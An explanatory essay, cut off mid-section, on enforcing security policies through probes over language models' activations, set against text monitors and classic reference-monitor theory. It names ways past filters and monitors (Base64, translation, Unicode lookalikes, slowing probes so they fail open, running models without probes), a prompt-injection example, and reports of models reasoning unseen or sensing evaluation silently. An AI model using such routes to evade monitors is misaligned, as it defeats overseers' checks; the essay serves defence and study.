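# Security policies written over the internal states of language models

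## Rules for language models, and what there is to read inside them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The companies that run these models write policies in ordinary language on what the models may and may not help with. A policy might forbid messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. Most of the software that enforces these policies inspects the text the user typed, the text the model wrote back, or both. Researchers have also begun to write security rules that apply to a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while turning input into output.

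A rule here is a formal condition with an action attached. The condition, or predicate, is true or false at any given moment. When it is true, the system takes the action, such as logging the exchange, alerting a person or stopping the model. A policy is usually broader and vaguer than any rule, so a single policy may need many rules, and they will still not cover some cases.

### Access control and intrusion detection

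Computer security has used rules of this form for decades, and two familiar kinds are useful for thinking about language models.

Access control determines who may do what to which object. A hospital's records system might have a rule that lets ward nurses read patient charts but no rule that lets them delete charts. When a nurse presses "delete", the system finds no matching rule and refuses. The decision is exact because each part of the request is clearly identified, the nurse by a login, the operation as "delete" and the chart by a record number.

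An intrusion detection system raises an alarm when activity matches a described pattern. Snort compares network traffic with a library of rules, each of which describes the traces of a known attack. YARA similarly searches files for strings and byte sequences typical of malicious software. These rules are plain text, so one organisation can write a rule and thousands of others can load it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes sharing rules for AI safety in the same way, with rules that combine small, labelled units of model behaviour.

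Access control is still useful around a language model, for example to decide which files an AI agent may open. But nobody can list every deceptive email in advance, so a rule about the content of a conversation has to work by resemblance, as intrusion detection does. It can therefore miss real violations and flag harmless text.

### A rule over text, and how to get past it

Suppose a company wants to stop its model from writing phishing messages, which pose as a trusted sender to get passwords or payment details out of the victim. A simple filter might be:

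`block if text contains "click" AND "confirm" AND "password"`

The filter catches a request for "an email telling customers to click this link and confirm their password". It misses a request for a friendly note from the bank's help desk asking Maria to follow the address below and re-enter her login details. That note would do the same harm without using any of the three words. Translation into French also defeats the filter, since "password" becomes "mot de passe". So does Base64, a standard way of rewriting data in a limited set of characters, which turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=". Many language models can decode such strings and carry out the request inside them.

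*GAVEL* (Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues, 2026), a set of conference slides on the same project, lists Base64, simple rephrasing and Unicode substitution as easy ways past text-based rules. Unicode substitution replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а". The filter then no longer finds a match, even though the text looks the same to a person.

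The filter also blocks legitimate messages, such as a security notice that warns staff never to click a link and confirm a password, because the notice contains all three words. Adding synonyms would catch more phishing but also block more security notices.

This is a good argument against keyword filters, but a weaker one against text monitors in general. A text monitor can also be a separate model that judges the input and output text, and a capable one can recognise a reworded or translated scam. Such monitors are now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the monitor reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Anyone proposing rules over a model's internals has to show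 that they add something to a competent text monitor, not just that they beat a keyword filter.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's list using the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

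An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. According to Rozenfeld and colleagues, these lists typically have between 3,000 and 8,000 entries in models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation computes about 65 million of these numbers over a 500-token exchange.

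One reason to expect some of these numbers to stay similar when the wording changes is that a model has to recover the meaning of a Base64 request somewhere in its computation before it can act on it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, provides some direct evidence on translation. It describes features, which are patterns in activations that researchers take to stand for concepts a person can name. When researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. However, "small" is an easy concept, and the experiment does not show whether something like "deceiving a customer" has an equally stable pattern across languages.

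Many features take the form of directions. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which nobody can picture but which obeys the same geometry. If activations tend to shift the same way whenever a concept is present, that shift is a direction. The simplest way to estimate one is to collect activations from texts with the concept (A⁺) and without it (A⁻), average each set, and subtract:

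v = mean(A⁺) − mean(A⁻)

This method needs labelled examples of the concept. An alternative is to use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn features without labels. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that a single direction compresses all the variety in how a concept shows up into one line, which may discard useful information.

### A probe worked by hand

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and returns a score for some property. The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper for a made-up model whose activations have only three numbers.

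A probe for the property "asking someone for a password" can be built from four example tokens. Two tokens from phishing messages have the activations (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), which average to (2, 1, 1). Two tokens from harmless messages have the activations (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 0), which average to (0, 2, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the phishing average gives the direction (2, −1, 0), whose entries are the probe's weights. The first activation tends to be higher when the property is present, so its weight is positive, and the second tends to be lower, so its weight is negative. The third has the same average in both groups, so its weight is zero.

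To score a new token, multiply each entry of its activation by the matching weight and add up the results. Mathematicians call this a dot product. For a new activation of (1.5, 0.5, 2):

score = (2 × 1.5) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0 × 2) = 2.5

The probe fires when a token's score is above a chosen threshold. The phishing average scores 3 and the harmless average scores −2, so the midpoint, 0.5, is a natural starting threshold. The new token scores 2.5, so the probe fires. A token with the activation (0.5, 2, 1) would score −1, and the probe would not fire.

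Real probes differ from this one mainly in size. Engineers usually fit the weights by training instead of subtraction, and some probes use a curved boundary between the two groups instead of a straight one. The basic linear version still needs only one multiplication per entry, or a few thousand for each token at each layer it reads. Probes are appealing in large part because running a second language model over the same text takes far more computation.

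People rarely care about the score of a single token, so the scores have to be combined. One simple method is to keep the highest score in each exchange. The table below shows that score for ten invented exchanges, four of which break the phishing policy.

| Exchange | Violation? | Highest score | Fires at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email in plain English | Yes | 4.1 | Yes |
| Phishing email in French | Yes | 2.6 | Yes |
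| Phishing text message, requested in Base64 | Yes | 1.2 | Yes |
| Phishing email inside a short story | Yes | −0.3 | No |
| Staff notice on how to spot phishing | No | 2.9 | Yes |
| Genuine password-reset email | No | 0.9 | Yes |
| Shop newsletter | No | −0.6 | No |
| Help with a spreadsheet | No | −1.8 | No |
| Recipe for lentil soup | No | −2.4 | No |
| Translation of a poem | No | −2.9 | No |

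Recall is the share of real violations that a monitor catches. The probe catches three of four, so its recall is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, which here is two of six, or 33%. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts the false positive rate to one in six, but the probe then misses the Base64 request, and recall falls to 50%. At a threshold of 3, the probe raises no false alarms but catches one violation in four. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. No threshold separates violations from harmless cases, because the staff notice scores higher than three of the four real violations, though a better probe might separate them.

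A false positive rate also means little without its unit, such as per token or per exchange. Suppose a probe wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless tokens, and a single firing is enough to flag the exchange. If the errors were independent, the probe would wrongly flag about 39% of harmless 500-token exchanges.

### Why interest in internals grew in 2026

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This gives a text monitor much more to examine than the answer alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations argued that the chain of thought offers a chance to watch for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, supports the first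 claim. In its tests, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

The evidence for fragility came later in the year, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, even in tests where nobody had asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter and less informative reasoning text. Astra seems both less likely to write down its reasoning and less reliant on doing so. When Astra did write at length, monitorability mostly recovered, although it still declined in a few test environments. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

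Later work by OpenAI suggests that Astra is part of a trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two proxies for monitorability, which are how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reasoning without a chain of thought improves as base models get better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also improve it. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over its chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

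Anthropic's interpretability team described a related finding in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's result on Astra and argues that the concern they raise makes it more urgent to monitor activations. Anthropic's result concerns what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, while OpenAI's concerns how much a monitor can learn from what the model writes. A model could gain the ability to reason silently and still write everything out.

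Both companies were testing their own models, so AISI's similar findings from outside are important. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties it depends on in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

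This makes evidence that does not depend on what a model writes more valuable, though it does not make activations any easier to interpret. There is some sign that activations can provide such evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to turn activations into readable descriptions. During Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model apparently took itself to be under evaluation but did not write this down. The researchers corroborated these cases with independent methods.

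### What text monitors keep in their favour

A large advantage of text is that anyone can read it. If a monitor flags an email, a reviewer, the user or a judge can read the email and disagree. A probe score of 2.5 gives them nothing to dispute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations as opaque to a human reader because they are lists of raw numbers. Their translation method partly addresses this by producing a readable description, but another model writes the description, and that model's training does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

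A text monitor is also easier to reuse on other models. It needs only a transcript, so it can check a model whose internals are inaccessible, and it can work on later models. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. In a new model, the first entry of the list may have nothing to do with passwords, so engineers have to fit the probe again.

Monitors can read a log of an agent's actions as well as its chain of thought. If an agent deletes a file, the command appears in the log even if the agent wrote little beforehand. In OpenAI's tests without deliberate evasion, Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its written reasoning was less useful. Astra was still generally harder to monitor when the monitor could see everything.

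A system could reasonably use both kinds of monitor. The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers, and that the two made uncorrelated errors. If each missed one violation in four, independently of the other, a system that raised an alarm when either fired would miss only one in sixteen. But it would also raise more false alarms. If each monitor flagged 2% of harmless exchanges, the two together would flag almost 4%.

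## What makes a policy enforceable

A rule that stops a model when a probe fires is an example of a monitor that observes a program as it runs and intervenes when necessary. Computer scientists have studied such monitors since the 1970s, and their theory shows which conditions a monitor can enforce exactly. The theory applies to any system, including a language model, if we can describe its behavior as a sequence of steps.

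### Policies as conditions on sequences

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) represents a run of a program as a sequence of steps, which can be as small as one memory access or as large as sending a message. It defines a policy as a predicate on the set of all runs the program could produce. A policy in this sense is closer to the condition inside a rule than to the ordinary-language policies that companies publish.

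A monitor observes only the current run, so it can enforce only policies that can be checked one run at a time. Suppose a policy forbids a program from revealing anything about a secret number, and the program prints "7". Telling whether the 7 depends on the secret would require comparing this run with another that has a different secret. This is an information-flow policy, and a monitor of single runs cannot enforce it exactly.

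A monitor that can only halt the program has a further handicap, which is that it cannot see the future. If the steps so far break the policy, the monitor has to stop the program, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before it takes them. Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. (The term comes from the study of concurrent programs and has nothing to do with AI safety.) If p(σ) means "the run σ is acceptable", then p is a safety property when every unacceptable run has a point of no return:

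if p(σ) is false, there is a step i such that p(τ) is false for every run τ that begins with the first i steps of σ

Access control fits this definition. Once a nurse has deleted a chart without permission, the policy has been violated and no later step can change that. "Every answer about medicines must include a dosage warning" does not fit, because the warning can still appear later in the answer. A halting monitor can stop the answer, but it cannot make the model write the warning.

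Two halting monitors running side by side enforce both of their policies, which makes it easy to build rules from several features. A rule stricter than the policy still enforces it, but may also stop acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids everything enforces every safety property but leaves no usable program.

### A two-state automaton for one feature

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. An automaton has states, a starting state and conditions for moving from one state to another. If the automaton has no move for the program's next step, the monitor halts the program. One example policy in the paper forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the "no file read" state, where it permits everything. Reading a file moves it to the "file read" state, where it permits everything except sending.

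The rule "stop when feature F exceeds t" fits the same scheme. Each step is a token with a score for F.

| State | Score at or below t | Score above t |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Continue, stay in Clear | Halt the model, move to Stopped |
| Stopped | No further tokens | No further tokens |

With the worked probe's threshold of 0.5, a model whose tokens scored −1.2, 0.3 and 2.5 would stop at the third token. No later score can undo the violation, so the condition is a safety property. The monitor needs only one state to enforce it, because the program halts when no move is permitted. It needs a second state when it has to remember something. For example, a rule could let an agent keep working after F exceeds t but refuse every later attempt to send an email. This is the file-reading example with a score in place of the file.

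Small changes to the condition can make it impossible for a halting monitor to enforce. Suppose the average score over the whole exchange must not exceed 0.5. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.4, so the finished exchange is acceptable, but after the first token the average is 0.9. The monitor must either halt an exchange that would have been acceptable or let the token through and risk a final average above 0.5.

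### Monitors that can change the output

Halting is a crude response, and software often has others. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, distinguish four kinds of monitor by what they can do to a program's actions:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
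- An edit automaton can do all of these.

For a language model, suppression could mean withholding a sentence, and insertion could mean adding a missing dosage warning. Steering goes further because it changes the model's activations, which alters the computation as well as the output.

Ligatti and colleagues also define what it means to enforce a property well. Soundness requires that everything an outsider can observe obeys the property. Transparency requires that the monitor leave the meaning of acceptable runs unchanged. Without transparency, a monitor can enforce any property by always producing the same harmless output, or none. Recall and the false positive rate measure how far a real monitor falls short of these requirements. Missing a phishing email violates soundness and lowers recall, while blocking a legitimate security notice violates transparency and raises the false positive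 rate.

Edit automata can enforce more than safety properties because they can hold actions back. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker describe a monitor that lets the program continue as if its actions had taken effect, but releases them only once the sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. If every run ends eventually, as exchanges with a language model do, an edit automaton can enforce any property that software can check and that an empty run satisfies. That includes the rule on average scores, provided that the user sees nothing until the answer is complete.

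The technique fails for actions that need the outside world. A monitor cannot simulate sending an email, receive a real reply, and then block the email. It also cannot retract text that a user has already read. A company that wants the stronger kind of enforcement therefore has to delay its model's answers, and many of an agent's actions cannot be delayed.

### Three demands on a monitor

The theory assumes that the monitor itself works. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, centres on the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what each user may do. For the monitor to work, it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

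A probe is nearly tamper-proof in the ordinary sense, because it runs as separate code and the model has no direct way to change its weights. But the model computes the numbers that the probe reads, so the user's prompt has some influence on the evidence used to judge it. A nurse, by contrast, cannot make "delete" look like "read" to a hospital's records system.

The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor is hard to meet. In one computer Anderson discusses, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended this check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf. For a policy over activations, the probe must check every token, however the model is run. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the probe. Even on a company's own servers, some methods for speeding up models can bypass the code that reads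 activations.

### Running a probe inside a live model

Undercurrent (Khatri, 2026) is an open-source library that deals with these practical problems. It runs probes inside the software that serves a model to its users. A short configuration file specifies which layers and tokens to read, which probe receives the activations, and what should happen next. The library does not include any trained probes.

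Each probe runs either inline or asynchronously. Generation pauses while an inline probe runs, and the probe can stop the request. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and only observes. It adds no delay, but the model may have written several more sentences by the time the probe reports a high score. In the terms of the theory, an inline probe is a truncation automaton, because stopping the request is the only intervention the first release offers. An asynchronous probe doesn't enforce anything by itself, but it can supply logs and alerts.

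An operator also has to decide what happens when an inline probe crashes or takes too long. A system that fails open lets the model continue without the probe's result, while one that fails closed stops the request. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a cut-off answer. An attacker who can slow the probe down can disable it, at least for a while, if the system fails open, or interrupt service for other people if it fails closed. By default, the library drops the time limit after five failures in a row and waits as long as the probe takes. The paper calls this mechanism a circuit breaker, after a common software pattern unrelated to the training method of the same name.

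Asynchronous probes raise a similar choice. In one test, Khatri attached a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token. When the library was allowed to discard activations, the model generated text at its normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 activations. When the library had to keep them all, throughput fell by 53%. A monitor that skips half the tokens is useful for gathering statistics, but it does not meet Anderson's second demand.

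Ordinary probes are much faster than the one in that test. On a laptop running GPT-2, a small model from 2019, eight inline probes, each containing a simple neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. Khatri gives no overhead figures for the graphics processors that run large models. These processors produce each token much faster, so the same probes would take up a larger share of the time.

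Stopping the model also involves a short delay. vLLM, a widely used serving program, schedules a whole step for many requests at once before it checks whether any of them should end. Khatri therefore expects at least one extra token after a probe fires, and a few under heavy load. This matters little for a long phishing email but more for a one-word answer. A server could compensate by holding back the most recent few tokens before sending them to the user. The library's support for vLLM is still experimental, and operators must turn off CUDA graphs, a common speed-up, because it bypasses the code that captures activations.

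### Enforcing a score and enforcing a policy

Anderson's third demand was that the monitor be small enough to verify. The operating system he criticised had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely. A linear probe is far smaller, with a few thousand multiplications and one comparison. An engineer can confirm that it computes the right score, but can't confirm in the same way that a high score means the model is helping with phishing, because that depends on what the model's billions of parameters do with every possible input.

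It helps to set the argument out in steps:

1. At every token, the system computes a score from the model's activations.
2. The score is a number, so software can check without error whether it is at or below t.
3. Later tokens cannot undo a score above t, so "no score exceeds t" is a safety property.
4. The monitor sees every score and can stop the model before any more output reaches the user.
5. The monitor can therefore enforce "no score exceeds t" exactly.
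6. The company's policy forbids help with phishing and does not mention scores.
7. The rule therefore enforces the policy only as well as scores above t track help with phishing.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on engineering, and a careful operator can nearly satisfy it. Most of the uncertainty is in the seventh, an empirical claim about a particular probe, a particular model and the people who use it.

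An example in Khatri's paper shows how much the fifth and seventh steps can differ. A probe trained to detect toxic comments from GPT-2's activations gave a friendly remark about a recipe a score of 0.025 and an insult a score of 0.991. With the threshold at 0.5, the library let the first through and stopped the second after a single token. But on 300 held-out test comments, the same probe was right only about 78% of the time, and the library would have applied the threshold exactly even when the score was wrong. Khatri presents the probe as a demonstration, not a usable toxicity detector, and warns that a probe should never be the only safety control.

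Conventional security has a similar gap, as Schneider acknowledges. The automaton that forbids sending after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, and some of those may be deeply buried. But a program has a limited number of operations that can send data, so a patient engineer can find them all. The ways of helping with phishing have no such limit, so developers can only test a probe on examples. Anderson noted in 1972 that this approach is weak, because a team of testers that fails to break into a system learns only that the system's security is unknown.

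The gap also affects text monitors. A classifier that reads the transcript produces a score too, and a server can enforce a threshold on that score just as exactly. The gap is therefore no reason to prefer text to activations. Whenever a company describes a threshold on either kind of score as enforcement of its policy, there is reason to ask for recall and false positive rates.

Even a monitor that reads an exchange perfectly might be unable to enforce a policy against helping with phishing. A phishing email written for a criminal can be identical to one written for a company that wants to test its own staff, and the requests can be identical too. Whether the model has helped with phishing then depends on who is asking and what they will do with the email. According to Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor may be unable to enforce policies that depend on facts hidden from it. The obvious remedy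 is to give the monitor some of those facts.

### Access control over concepts

One fact a company can establish is who the user is. Anderson pictures permissions as a table with users and programs in the rows, and files and devices in the columns. Each cell states what that user may do. An invented version for a language model could have features in its columns:

| User | Exploit writing | Explaining a known flaw | Mass destruction of data |
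|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Deny | Log | Deny |
| Vetted security tester | Log | Allow | Deny |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. When the feature's score exceeds its threshold, "deny" stops the model, "log" records the exchange and lets it continue, and "allow" does nothing.

The rows work as they would in any access-control system, but the columns list concepts instead of files. When a records system denies access to a chart, the contents never reach the user. A feature rule against exploit writing restricts only what the model goes on to produce in that exchange. The model still contains everything it learned about exploits, and it must already have begun the relevant computation for the score to rise. If another wording leads to the same code without raising the score, the rule has no effect.

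The system can also distinguish between operations on a file, such as reading, writing and running it. It is much less clear that a feature can distinguish writing an exploit from explaining one, repairing the flaw behind it, or refusing to help. Because the score is a matter of degree, every "deny" and "log" in the table also depends on a threshold, which introduces its own errors. A company that has checked who its users are can therefore apply the table's distinctions between users exactly, but its distinctions between requests only approximately.

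Anthropic runs a system that looks much like this table. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers of access for security professionals:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and exploit development, for up to 75 approved users per organisation.
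- Specialized Access covers authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government.

Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may block work their tier permits, as one would expect if the system can identify a user's tier exactly but can only estimate which activity a request involves.

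It is less certain that the safeguards Anthropic relaxes read activations. On an earlier version of the programme's page, also from October 2026, Anthropic offered "reduced blocking classifiers" but did not specify what they read. The clearest link comes from NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products. According to its account of Claude Opus 5, a probe screens the model's activations across all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier, and vetted defenders can have the resulting blocks lifted. The same safeguards let every user look for flaws in source code but block the search for flaws in compiled programs, where the work is more often offensive.

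If that is right, Anthropic combines a probe with an identity check. It may switch the probe off for vetted users, or keep it running and replace "deny" with "log" when it fires. The second seems more likely, because Anthropic by default requires members of the programme to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic was already giving some trusted users access to models whose output its real-time classifiers did not restrict.

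### Rules on tool calls and data flows

Knowing who is logged in does not show who is giving the agent instructions. For example, an agent working for a vetted tester may read a web page that contains a hidden command to send the tester's files to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. Some of the strongest defences against it apply deterministic rules to the agent's actions and need no access to activations.

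*CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), describes how that system splits work between two language models. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts information from untrusted material such as web pages, and cannot give instructions to the first. A separate interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the call and these labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

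Suppose a user asks the agent to send notes to a colleague, and a web page supplies a different address. The interpreter labels that address as coming from the page, so a policy can block its use without either model having to detect the attack. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, and completed tasks about as well as before.

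CaMeL's labels also offer a way around the problem with information flow. Schneider points out that a monitor can prevent unwanted flows by enforcing a stricter policy that also rules out some harmless behaviour. For example, a policy that rejects every address from an untrusted page will reject some genuine ones. The guarantee still depends on the software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that features of the language make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information goes.

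Progent uses a simpler kind of rule, in which an operator lists the tools an agent may use and the settings it may use them with. The operator can also specify a fallback for blocked calls. For example, a rule might allow emails only to addresses inside the company. *Progent* (2025) also describes how a language model can set these restrictions for each request, so that the agent gets only the access it needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two weaknesses. The guarantees are only as good as the rules, which people mostly write by hand and can get wrong. And if the system updates its rules after reading a malicious tool result, it may loosen them by mistake.

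Both systems also have a gap between rule and policy, but it is narrower. Software can check the rule "Send no email outside the company" almost completely, because the recipient's address is part of the call. It cannot check "No help with phishing" in the same way. If a user asks for a phishing email and copies the text out of the chat window, the model has called no tool. If an agent sends the email, the instruction, the recipient and the text may all trace back to the authorised user, so the labels provide no grounds for refusing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* similarly notes that Progent does not address attacks on text output.

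A feature could be useful here alongside ordinary tool rules. A company could add a second state to an agent's tool rules, so that the agent loses access to email for the rest of the session once the phishing score exceeds t. After a false alarm, the user would lose only one tool instead of the whole session. If the probe missed a violation, the limits on recipients would still apply.

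## What a rule can name: features as the objects of policy

A record number works well in a hospital's access rules because it always refers to the same chart, every request for that chart includes it, no request for another chart does, and it stays the same when the hospital upgrades its software. A rule over a language model's internals has to name a feature instead, and a feature gets its meaning from training and from people's attempts to interpret it. To do the chart number's job, a feature would have to pass four tests:

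- It has a stable meaning, so it stands for the same concept across languages, subjects and styles of writing.
- It is present whenever the model uses the concept.
- It is absent when the model does not.
- It survives updates to the model.

Recall and the false positive rate measure the second and third tests. Both numbers mean little until the first test is settled, because a tester has to know which exchanges count as examples of the concept. The first three tests also apply to text monitors, but the fourth is mainly a problem for features.

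### What "personal information" could mean

Suppose a company forbids its model from helping anyone trick people into giving up personal information. A nurse asks the model how privacy law applies to patient records. A shop asks for a delivery form with a space for the customer's address. A scammer asks for a message that will get a stranger to reveal an address. A customer types in their own address while ordering a sofa. A feature labelled "personal information" could track any of the first three columns below.

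| Exchange | Topic is personal information | Contains someone's data | Asks someone for data | Deceives that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's question about privacy law | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shop's delivery form | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Scammer's message | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer giving an address | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A feature for the topic would flag everyone, including the scammer, while a feature for the data would flag only the customer. The policy forbids an act, and describing that act requires both of the last two columns. The deception may not show in the wording, as with phishing emails.

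The model may also be reading about an act that someone else performed. A user might paste in a scam message and ask whether it is genuine. A rule that checks only the tokens the model writes would handle many such cases, but the model might quote the message while explaining what is wrong with it.

### Directions from labelled contrasts

The simplest candidate is a difference-of-means direction, v, like the worked probe's. Its meaning depends as much on the harmless examples as on the harmful ones. In an idealised model, the topic, the request and the deception add directions t, r and d to the activation, so scam messages average t + r + d. If the harmless examples are recipes and poems, which contain none of the three, subtracting their mean gives v = t + r + d. If they are genuine delivery forms, which average t + r, it gives v = d.

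If the three directions are perpendicular and one unit long, the first version scores the scam 3, the form 2 and the nurse's question 1, while the second scores them 1, 0 and 0. Real activations do not divide this neatly, but the arithmetic shows why a probe trained only against unrelated text tends to detect a topic.

There is good evidence that a probe trained on suitable examples can detect more than a request's topic. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Some of their harmless examples contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The test set used new sources, new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in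 capitals.

On that test set, the probe's AUROC was 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only the ranking, so a rule would still need a threshold.

The same project nearly produced a probe that detected the wrong feature. In an early version of the data, only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers noticed and cleaned the data. A direction has no built-in label, so its users have to test what it represents on cases that separate the intended concept from features that usually occur with it.

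Directions do less well on the fourth test. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested whether probes trained on a base model still worked after routine changes to that model. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, left the probes largely intact, but fine-tuning a small share of the weights often made them unreliable. The signal usually survived the update but no longer lined up with the probe's direction. Realigning the activations sometimes fixed this without new labels. The failure isn't visible in the running system, so an operator has to retest the probes after each such update.

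The threshold can also fail separately. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares results on the same prompts before and after a model update, with the probe and threshold held fixed. Between a base Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate stayed within a factor of two, although earlier work on the same update had found lower accuracy at most layers. A change of that size could still double the number of false alarms that people have to review.

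Moving a probe to a different model is harder. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports attempts on 30 pairs of models, using unlabelled text to map one model's activations onto the other's. Difference-of-means probes transferred best and matched or beat probes fitted by logistic regression, the usual training method. On the main tasks, the transferred probes did better than chance, but not nearly well enough for a rule that blocks people.

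### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

A labelled direction can detect only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders offer a way round this by learning a large dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, in which an encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild an approximation x̂:

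z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z therefore comes from the same arithmetic as the worked probe's score, except that training chooses the weights without labels for any concept. Each feature also has its own direction in the decoder, and x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant.

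Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases in proportion to the value of each active feature, so that only a few are active at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. For example, an OpenAI autoencoder for GPT-4o had a dictionary of about 512,000 features and kept 64 per token.

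The features come out numbered, without names. To label one, researchers show a language model the passages on which the feature is most active and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. They can then check whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it, and a rule about researchers built on that label would have flagged Italian places.

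### The record of sparse autoencoders as detectors

If these features matched a model's own concepts, a probe built from a few of them should be less affected by accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those.

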